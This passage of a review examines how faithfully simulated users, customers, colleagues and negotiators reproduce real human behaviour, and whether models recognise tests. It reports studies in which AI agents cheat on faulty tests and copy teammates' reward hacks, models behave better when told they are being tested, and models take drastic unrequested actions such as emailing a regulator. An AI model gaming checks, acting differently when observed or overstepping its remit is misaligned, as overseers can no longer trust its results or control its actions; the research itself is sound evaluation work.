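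$$D = (27.1 - 27.1) - (20.5 - 8.2) = -12.3\ \text{points}$$

with a 95 per cent interval from −17 to −8. If Luna had pushed back ten points more often in both situations, $D$ would have been the same, because a constant excess cancels out.

Luna's pushback depended more on whether a language-model judge considered the assistant's position correct:

| Assistant's reply | Real users pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
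|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row covers conversations in which the assistant agreed with a mistaken user. In one, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because crossing the edge takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, refuted the claim it was supposed to hold by objecting that the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system.

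Luna's average pushback was the same after a challenge as after an endorsement because two opposite differences cancelled out. Luna pushed back 4.9 points more after a challenge than after an endorsement when the assistant's position was correct, and 9.3 points less when it was incorrect. The averages imply that the judge considered roughly a quarter of the positions incorrect. With fewer incorrect positions in the sample, Luna would have shown a small positive response to a challenge, though still a weaker one than people's.

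Huang suggests that the simulator has a "curse of knowledge" and reacts like an expert checking facts rather than a person with an opinion. The pattern fits this explanation, but Huang looked for it after seeing the data and did not measure what the users or the simulator knew. The pattern is also weaker with another judge. In the 144 challenges that Claude Opus 5.5 labelled, pushback roughly doubled when the challenge was incorrect, from 25.4 to 49.5 per cent for Luna and from 13.8 to 26.6 per cent for real users.

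The size of the stance gap also depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2 per cent of Luna's messages said that the assistant had misread the request, often beginning "I meant". Huang calls these messages repairs and leaves them out of the pushback figures. Real users wrote them after 5.7 per cent of challenges, and both groups seldom did so after an endorsement. If a share $f$ of all repairs is really pushback, the gap becomes

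$$D = -0.122 + 0.148f$$

Of 40 such messages from Luna, 19 insisted on the original request in different words, and at least 12 of those fitted the definition of pushback. So $f$ is between about 0.3 and 0.5, and $D$ is between −8 and −5 points. The gap would disappear if about 82 per cent of the repairs were pushback.

Other simulators came closer to people:

| Simulator | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Change (points) | $D$ (points) |
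|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 | +8 |

The Claude models each had only about 100 conversations of each kind, so their gaps could be entirely due to chance. Even so, Sonnet and Opus responded significantly more to a challenge than Luna did in the same conversations.

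### Level and sensitivity

The level of a behaviour is how often it occurs overall, and its sensitivity is how much that changes when the assistant does something different. Averaged over challenges and endorsements, Sonnet's level of pushback was 26 percentage points higher than real users', but its sensitivity was close to theirs. A simulator that pushed back 14.35 per cent of the time after either would match real users' average level exactly but have no sensitivity.

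Sensitivity matters most when a developer compares two versions of an assistant. Suppose one version challenges users, the other agrees with them, and the developer counts how often users push back. If the rates in Huang's sample held, real users would push back against the first version two and a half times as often as against the second, a difference of about 12 points. Luna would show no difference, and Opus would show a difference of almost 20 points.

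*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found a similar split in survey experiments. Three language models answered as each of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a trial of 11 messages about climate change. On a 100-point scale, the models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points, about as much as simple regression models fitted to human data. But they missed the messages' average effects by about 9 points, twice the regression models' error. Choosing the prompt that best matched the answers of people who saw no message made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Survey answers differ from chat messages, but a developer would make the same mistake by choosing a simulator for its typical answers and then trusting it to predict a change.

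Simulated users can rank models in the same order as real users and still react differently. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four AI models, then had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated participants reproduced the people's overall ranking of the models. However, they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow, and their feedback changed over the conversation in a different way from real participants' feedback.

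Zhou and colleagues build sensitivity into a score. They measure how much the share of negative reactions rises after an agent's error, among reactions that are clearly positive or negative, and compare the rise for simulated and real users:

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{sim}}-\Delta_{\text{real}}|}{2}\right)$$

A simulator can score high on this scale even if it misses a change in how real users react. For example, if real users' negative reactions rose by 12 points after an error and the simulated users' didn't change, the simulator would still score 94 out of 100.

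Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or give in to them even when they are wrong, depend heavily on sensitivity. Many of these tests have a simulated user dispute what the assistant says and record whether the assistant backs down, which is a fault only if the assistant was right. Huang argues that a user like Luna applies pressure mainly when the assistant is wrong, so the test measures fact-checking more than the ability to hold a position against disagreement. "Mainly" is too strong for cases where the user is responding to a challenge from the assistant. Most of those challenges were correct, so about three fifths of Luna's pushback was against correct ones, compared with about three quarters of people's. Test designers can avoid part of the problem by telling the simulated user to dispute correct answers.

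That instruction doesn't help with the opposite case, in which an assistant flatters a mistaken user. Real users seldom objected when the assistant endorsed their errors, so the two could go on reinforcing the same false belief. Luna objected 58.1 per cent of the time, so in a longer test it would often interrupt the reinforcement that the test was meant to expose.

### Judges, silent users and selected conversations

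Most of these results rely on language models to label the messages. Huang's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the simulators and belongs to the same family as Luna. Its agreement with Claude Opus 5.5 was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It found only about 45 per cent of the disagreements in a public set with human labels. It also missed some short messages in which real users sent a challenged request again, which would make real users' response to a challenge look smaller than it was. On samples of 100 conversations, an Opus judge also found a negative stance gap, but a Sonnet judge put it at +2 points.

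Human checks elsewhere suggest that judges are more reliable about large differences. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a GPT-5.4 mini judge assessed which of two simulated users was more faithful to a real one. It agreed with human labels on 80.5 per cent of pairs whose scores differed by one point and 97.4 per cent of pairs whose scores differed by at least three. The check left out pairs that the judge had scored equally, which are probably the hardest.

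Users who leave without replying also complicate the comparison. Real users left more often after a challenge, and the log doesn't show whether they were annoyed, satisfied or called away. Huang's main comparison excludes them, so it may over-represent people inclined to argue. In a random sample of 300 conversations that included them, with silence counted as no pushback, real users pushed back after 14.0 per cent of challenges and 6.7 per cent of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 23.8 per cent of challenges and 33.3 per cent of endorsements. The stance gap widened to −17 points.

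The selection of conversations probably matters more. Huang used a text-ranking program to find likely challenges and drew on the top 0.6 per cent, so the challenges in the sample are blunt. In a random sample of 50 challenges, real users pushed back only 8 to 10 per cent of the time, about as often as they did after endorsements in the main sample. That is too few conversations to settle the rate, but people may react much less to an ordinary, tactful challenge. Huang also used different methods to find the challenges and the endorsements, and the two groups differ in topic and date. In the largest batch selected by a single method, the gap shrank to −8 points, and its interval reached zero.

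Language models may also have been trained on the conversations, since WildChat is public. None of Luna's messages reproduced the real one, but a model can learn how a conversation tends to go without memorising it. This training should make a simulator look more like the real users, so it is unlikely to explain Luna's gap. It is a greater concern for simulators that did well, especially UserLM, whose developers trained it on WildChat.

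## How realistic are simulated customers, negotiators and colleagues?

Unlike a simulated user, a counterpart agent may have no interest in the tested agent's success. A customer may decide not to buy, and a colleague may be too busy to help. In a negotiation over price alone, every dollar the tested agent loses goes to the other side. A simulated counterpart can therefore talk just like a person and still spoil a test by making decisions a person wouldn't.

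*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares how people and language models bargain over a price. The seller's minimum was $225,000. People settled at about $230,000, the midpoint between the two sides' limits, which implies that the buyer would pay at most about $235,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drifted towards $225,000 whether they were buying or selling. An agent that buys at $225,000 gains the full $10,000 between the limits, but it would gain only about half of that from a typical human seller. A developer who tested a buying agent only against these models would therefore overestimate how well it negotiates with people.

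### What current tests assume about the other party

Several tests build on *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023), an environment in which two language models, or a model and a person, each play a character with a private goal. A judge then rates them on seven dimensions, listed in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), including whether they reached their goals, kept their secrets and behaved believably. The goals are fixed in advance, so a character may fail to reach its goal but has no reason to abandon it. A single meeting is also weak evidence of how a character would behave over a long relationship. In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), models with a simple memory reached fewer of their goals as the interactions accumulated, while people did consistently well.

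*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) uses the same platform to simulate the staff of an invented software company. The tested agent has 175 tasks and can message colleagues, all played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from short profiles. In one task, it has to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. It proposes Thursday at 10:30, and both accept. In another task, filling in a tax form, the agent can earn three of the eight points by asking the finance director about two ambiguous questions. These simulated colleagues have the answers and little reason to withhold them.

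Xu and colleagues examined the 41 tasks that involved simulated colleagues in an early version and found a problem with a colleague in only one run, caused by an ambiguous role description. This is good evidence that the simulated colleagues follow their instructions, but it doesn't show that real colleagues would be as helpful. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would be. In one example, people in a product meeting were inconsistent or uncooperative several times, while GPT-4.1's continuation of the same meeting contained a single inconsistency, covered several topics in 30 turns and ended the meeting. An agent will find it easier to coordinate with colleagues like these than with those in most offices.

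Newer tests simulate the company in more detail. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises earlier simulated workplaces for having no history and no employees with different views. *AutoBuddy* (2026) generates an organisation, gives the agent one employee's workspace and colleagues' requests, and computes the correct outcomes from the organisation's records. The added detail gives simulated colleagues more to disagree about, but whether they disagree realistically still depends on the model playing them.

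In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), language models act for both sides of a market. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant, asks about the menu and amenities, and pays for an order. Its score is

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is twice the average price of the items the customer wants, and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, an $18 order that meets every requirement scores 40 − 18 = 22. The same order at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for scores −18. Real diners know less exactly what they want, and many would be happy to eat indoors.

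*TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses a formula with random variation to determine how the counterpart bargains, and a language model only puts its moves into words. There are six families of counterpart behaviour, and each tested agent plays 1,800 episodes. As with traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, every agent meets the same opponents. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues for such control because a tester can set an artificial negotiator's warmth and dominance and hold them steady, whereas people interpret the same instructions differently. But to predict an agent's results in real use, the tester also needs to know how common each type of negotiator is.

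### Customers who decide not to buy

To test whether simulated customers make realistic decisions, researchers need real customers with something at stake. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations in which an AI sales agent tried to sell parents a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment. These parents had no assigned goal, so they were free to lose interest, unlike the role-players in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

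Chen calls a simulator's ability to reproduce such decisions decision fidelity, and measures it with a next-turn test at three points in each conversation. The simulator also receives the parent's profile. A language model then scores the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seems to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias is the simulated score minus the real one. In one case the parent wrote "Busy" (0) and the simulator wrote "How much?" (3), a bias of 3.

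The main comparison covered 374 conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers. Chen averaged the bias within each conversation and then subtracted the buyers' average from the non-buyers':

$$\Delta = \bar D_{\text{non-buyers}} - \bar D_{\text{buyers}} = 0.396 - 0.092 = 0.304$$

The outcome-conditioned contrast has a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 0.46. An error that is the same for everybody cancels out, as it does in Huang's stance gap.

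| Simulator | Bias, non-buyers | Bias, buyers | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, with permission to disengage | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

The simulator overstated interest among people who never bought. Resistance appeared in 25.1 per cent of their real messages but only 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. Messages that showed them considering a purchase made up 21.9 per cent of the real set and 40.1 per cent of the simulated set, while those that showed them deciding to buy made up 4.3 per cent of both. The simulator also matched eventual buyers less well than their small average bias suggests. Their share of "considering" messages was 33.7 per cent in the real set and 46.6 per cent in the simulated set, so opposite differences elsewhere on the scale must have offset most of the effect on the average.

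Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient, or not respond at all. This cut the shortfall in non-buyers' resistance from 11.6 to 1.7 percentage points. But the simulator became more reluctant when playing any customer, including those who in reality went on to pay, and the contrast between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning which customers should be uninterested.

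That conclusion sets too high a standard for a simulator, because the conversation doesn't fully reveal who will buy. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One has privately lost interest and writes "No need" (0), while the other asks about the price (3) and later pays. A perfect simulator that sees only the conversation would write each reply half the time, so its average score would be 1.5. Its bias would be +1.5 for the non-buyer and −1.5 for the buyer, a contrast of 3, even though its mix of replies was right.

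The simulator with permission to disengage shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. About 72 per cent of the service's customers didn't buy. Weighting the results to match that share gives this simulator an average bias of only +0.02, compared with +0.31 for the original. Permission to disengage may therefore have reduced the bias more than Chen suggests. Researchers could test this by training a model on other real conversations to predict the next reply, then measuring how large a contrast remains when that model also isn't given the outcome.

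Even allowing for this objection, the original simulator resisted too rarely. With the right overall mix of replies, its rate would have been between the buyers' 16.0 per cent and the non-buyers' 25.1 per cent, but it resisted about 13.5 per cent of the time with both groups.

The error was also larger after some sales tactics than others. After a sales pitch, 45.3 per cent of real customers were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2 per cent of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 per cent. A developer who rewarded an agent for getting simulated customers to consider a purchase would therefore overestimate the value of pitching, and could train the agent to pitch too much.

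Despite the paper's title, the test doesn't measure how often customers leave in silence, because it uses only points where the real customer replied. The evidence also comes from one service in one country. No human annotators checked the labels, though a judge from a different model family found a similar contrast (0.35) in 150 of the conversations.

### Artificial partners and real people

In teamwork, an unrealistic partner can make an agent look worse than it is. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill a pot with onions, wait for the soup and deliver it. They trained some agents with other AI agents, including copies of themselves, and others with a model that imitated recorded human players. They then tested the agents with a second imitation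 model, fitted to different recorded games, in place of a human partner.

The agents that had trained only with other agents did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the simulated human. Those that had trained with a human model did much better with it. When 60 real people replaced the simulated human, the agents trained with a human model still did better overall, but by a smaller margin. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the margin shrank because people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, the inflexible agents always carried the soup along the same route, even when someone was in the way. People learned to move aside, but the simulated human did not learn during play, so it made the agents' inflexibility look more harmful than it was with real people.

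The study also explains why preparing for an ideal partner is riskier than preparing for an ideal opponent. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistake leaves the agent better off than it expected, whereas a partner's mistake in teamwork hurts both of them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent expects a reward of 8 with a perfect partner but gets 1 when the partner makes the wrong move.

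Simulated partners have since proved useful for choosing among agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained an agent with varied partners in many randomly generated kitchens. It had the highest average score with other AI agents, with imitation models and with 73 people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), another new training method worked well with both imitation models and 40 people. But Zhang and colleagues tested people in only two kitchens, and picking the best agent is easier than predicting how much soup it will deliver with a human partner.

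For negotiation, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had students from a business school's negotiation course bargain with GPT-5. They scored each side by its share of the "pie", the total gain from making a deal instead of walking away:

$$p_i = \frac{u_i - b_i}{\sum_j (u_j - b_j)}$$

Here $u_i$ is what the deal is worth to side $i$, and $b_i$ is what that side would get without one. When GPT-5 and the students bargained over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the pie on average. In a job negotiation over several terms, the students took 53.8 per cent, but that small lead could be due to chance. The students had received coaching just before the job negotiation, so the two results don't show which kind of bargaining GPT-5 is better at.

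In a third exercise, each negotiator faced another of the same kind, and the score was the share of the largest possible pie that the pair created together:

| Pair | Share of the largest possible pie |
|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 96.0% |
| Two students | 87.4% |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% |

A simulated negotiator may be better or worse than a trained person at finding a deal that suits both sides, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues also ranked 13 models by having them negotiate with one another. Only GPT-5 negotiated with people, so it is unknown whether the ranking would hold with human counterparts.

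People and language models can also achieve similar total gains while bargaining differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had language models play the same games. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. But GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of it accepted most offers, while people proposed trades that were closer to even and rejected more of them. No group mixed people and models. If GPT-4o accepts poor offers from other negotiators as readily as it accepted offers from its copies, an agent that makes greedy offers will do better against it than against people.

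### Colleagues who cheat

Counterparts can also change how an agent behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade, or it could report the fault. Some agents could see a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions had been accepted. Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained:

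| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

Agents seem to have treated the accepted label partly as permission. When an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But a cheat also shows other agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which may be why rejection didn't stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better, cutting the number of cheaters in one experiment from 54 to 18 out of 84.

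An agent that rarely cheats when tested alone or among honest colleagues could cheat far more often in a workplace where somebody has already taken a shortcut. To predict how often it will cheat in real use, a developer would need to know how often somebody takes that first shortcut. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence about this. The teammates were also all AI agents, so the results don't show whether a human colleague's shortcut would spread in the same way.

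### When the real counterpart is also an AI agent

More of the real counterparts may soon be AI agents. Bansal and colleagues expect markets in which customers and businesses both delegate to agents, and Google has already launched protocols for agents to communicate and pay. A language model is a natural stand-in for such agents in a test, which needs to include the ways they behave differently from people. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. This bias might not appear in a simulation with humanlike customers.

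Simulated customers built from AI agents stay realistic only while the real market uses similar agents. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A business that tuned its own agent to customers using one of these models could get quite different results after they switched to another. Simulated traffic fitted to human drivers will similarly go out of date if many of the surrounding cars become automated.

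The amount of competition matters as well. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that trained only in isolated, one-to-one negotiations and made far fewer deals once rival agents competed with it for scarce customers. Training against rivals prevented that drop, but the new version failed because some of its inputs had different values in use than in training.

Testers also need to reproduce the instructions that people give their agents. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly, so a simulated market of a hundred copies of one model with the same default prompt would probably look too uniform.

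## Do people and models behave differently when they know what they face?

Drivers may follow a car more closely if they know it is automated, and customers may word a request differently for a chatbot than for a person. Recordings made before the automated car or chatbot was introduced do not include these changes, so simulated people that copy the recordings perfectly could still be wrong about how people will treat it. A language model being tested may also act differently if it recognises that its user is artificial.

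### Drivers and pedestrians around automated vehicles

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) summarises several field studies that found people follow automated cars more closely. In one, at Texas A&M University, drivers felt more comfortable behind an automated Chevrolet Bolt and kept a shorter headway, the time gap to the car ahead. Four others also found shorter headways or gaps. A Dutch experiment suggested that drivers might exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them. It used the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a person secretly does what participants believe a machine is doing.

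These studies don't show that people react to the automation itself, because an automated car that changes speed gradually is easier to follow closely whether or not the driver behind knows it is automated. Critics of the Dutch experiment argue instead that drivers respond more to their trust in the technology than to how the car moves.

People's expectations of how an automated car will behave seem to affect how they drive around it. In two experiments, researchers told drivers beforehand how the automated car would behave, and the drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of it than in front of a human-driven car at junctions without traffic lights. Three studies that gave no such briefing found no significant difference. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reviews these results and adds an experiment on overtaking when another vehicle is oncoming. Participants knew whether the oncoming vehicle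 was automated but were not told how it would behave, and they overtook in much the same way in both cases. Knowing that a car is automated may therefore have little effect by itself, and believing that it will give way may have more. None of these experiments compared the two effects directly.

Results for pedestrians conflict. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) describes three Wizard of Oz studies. In one, people were less comfortable crossing in front of the supposedly automated car, but in the other two they crossed much as they did in front of ordinary cars. The cars in such studies move slowly for safety, so the results may not apply to faster traffic. Most cyclists interviewed for *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) said an empty driver's seat made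 little difference to them, though some became more cautious.

We can't tell from people's first encounter with automated cars how they will behave once they are used to them. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a concern that pedestrians will learn that automated cars always stop, and will step out wherever they like. In a virtual-reality study of a four-lane road, *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), people's usual crossing habits did not significantly predict how they behaved around automated cars. The paper concludes that experience with automated cars matters more than these habits. A non-significant result is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the habits were measured by survey.

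Even a modest change in how closely drivers follow could make a simulation miss a crash. In an invented example, old recordings show drivers keeping a 1.5-second gap, but they keep only 1.2 seconds behind a robotaxi. At 15 m/s, those gaps are 22.5 and 18 metres. The robotaxi brakes hard, and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.3 seconds later, after travelling 19.5 metres before slowing. A simulated driver that reproduced the old recordings perfectly would stop 3 metres short of the robotaxi, but the real driver would hit it.

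One remedy is to let a simulated driver's parameters depend on the vehicle ahead. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) fits such a model to data from 63 people who drove in a simulator among varying numbers of automated trucks. With more trucks, drivers may change how they follow, or they may just be behind trucks more often. The study aims to separate these two effects. It also cites a 2014 experiment in which drivers kept shorter headways after exposure to closely spaced platoons. If such effects last, a driver's behaviour may depend on earlier traffic as well as the vehicle ahead.

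### Writing to a chatbot

A company preparing its first chatbot may have only records of customers talking to its staff. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that people sent to human service agents with messages that people sent to a language-model chatbot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 per cent higher on politeness, 5.3 per cent higher on grammar and 1.4 per cent higher on variety of vocabulary. Differences in useful detail, clarity and emotion were below 1 per cent and could be due to chance.

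The messages came from real service chats, so people who reached a human may have had different problems from those who reached the chatbot. Zhang and Yu cite an earlier study that comes closer to isolating the effect. In that study, the involvement of human agents in a chat service was either disclosed or concealed, and people wrote longer and more complex messages when they knew humans were involved.

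To see whether the difference matters in practice, Zhang and Yu trained a small language model to identify what each person wanted, using 13,000 opening messages to human agents, and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Adding rewritten copies of the training messages, some blunter and some more elaborate, improved accuracy by 2.9 per cent. Training on the blunter copies alone, which were supposed to resemble messages to chatbots, reduced accuracy by 2.6 per cent.

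Zhang and Yu attribute the drop to the narrow range of styles, but the blunt copies also exaggerated the bluntness of real messages to chatbots. Real messages to chatbots scored about 5 per cent lower than messages to human agents on grammar and 1 per cent lower on vocabulary, whereas the blunt copies scored 16 and 13 per cent lower. A developer who tells a simulated user to be terse, because people are terse with chatbots, could easily overdo it in the same way.

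Logs of an earlier chatbot are a better source, but people also adapt to the particular chatbot they are using. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied WildChat conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted their style to ChatGPT's about as much as people adapt to one another's. A recorded message therefore partly reflects the chatbot it was written to. ChatGPT adapted to its users' style far more than people do. A language model playing the user might also copy the agent too readily, though Blevins studied ChatGPT only as an assistant.

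### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness". To detect it, they can ask the model whether a conversation is a test, look for unprompted remarks about being tested in its reasoning, or examine its internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, it identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time for every model. Larger models tend to detect tests better, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025).

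In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how much real users' messages help keep a model from recognizing a test. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write the next reply. Another copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each conversation was a test. Monitors also searched the first copy's reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how it was being overseen.

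| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoned that it was in a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new reply | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The third row and those below it show how much the results depend on the measure. On the tests for cheating, the judge recognised every conversation as a test, but the tested model reasoned about a safety test in only 1.2 per cent of them. The conversations with a new reply were as hard to recognise as real ones. But this method covers only a single reply, and the tasks differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the user's realism. The judge often relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

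Experiments with Petri come closer to isolating it. Petri is an auditing tool from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In an audit, one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents both the setting and the results of the tested model's tool calls. To measure realism, a judge compares an audit with a real conversation and picks the one it thinks is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the audit, so 50 per cent would mean that it can't tell them apart.

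*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes giving an auditor a tool that imitated real WildChat messages, to make the user's messages more lifelike. The auditor then ran 50 audits for sycophancy. The win rate for the first message rose from 23 to 47 per cent, but the rate for whole conversations didn't improve. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour as a giveaway in 7 per cent of cases, down from 21 per cent. It still cited the harmful subject matter and the tidy plots, writing in one case that people in a real crisis "rarely follow such a neat narrative arc". Wordiness and politeness, which distinguish simulated customers from people in τ-bench, are therefore only some of the cues.

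The win rates call for caution because judges favour whichever conversation comes second, as Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, as in the sycophancy experiment, the win rate overstated realism by 28 to 45 percentage points compared with the model's own ratings of single conversations. A change measured with the same judge, such as the rise from 23 to 47 per cent, is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

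Sometimes a model can tell from the task itself that it is being tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool descriptions and code. Even with these materials, the win rate was close to zero in a scenario where the tested model could prevent its own shutdown. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real materials to the new version raised it to 19.3 per cent.

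Real conversations can also arouse suspicion of a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests from real users, the models' output included a statement that they might be in a test about 1 per cent of the time. A realistic simulated user should therefore arouse about as much suspicion as a real user making the same request, and that level may be above zero.

### Does the model act differently?

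A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise. Kissane and colleagues looked for a change in behaviour using programming tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete only by cheating. The real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. But with only 50 audits in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The judge also identified most of the audits even with the real materials, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

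Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found changes in behaviour. At each turn, their auditor drafted several actions, a copy of the tested model critiqued their realism, and another copy chose the action most like real use.

| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, refined audits | Concerning behaviour |
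|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The refined audits also changed what the models were asked to do, so three of the models may have behaved well in the ordinary audits for reasons other than recognising them. Sonnet had refused openly harmful requests, but it complied more often when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the ordinary audits largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. The refined audits no longer created the conditions that led to this.

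In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), more plausible scenarios and a filter for unrealistic auditor behaviour cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent, but misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the models tested. Several models acted on their own initiative less often, probably because they missed opportunities to misbehave that now came later and were less obvious.

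A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes only what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a planted opportunity to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This is good evidence that Fable 5.2 changes its conduct when told of a test, though the results come from a single task and peralice calls them tentative. The added line could also have worked as a warning to behave well, and it is a much stronger cue than a simulated customer who writes too politely.

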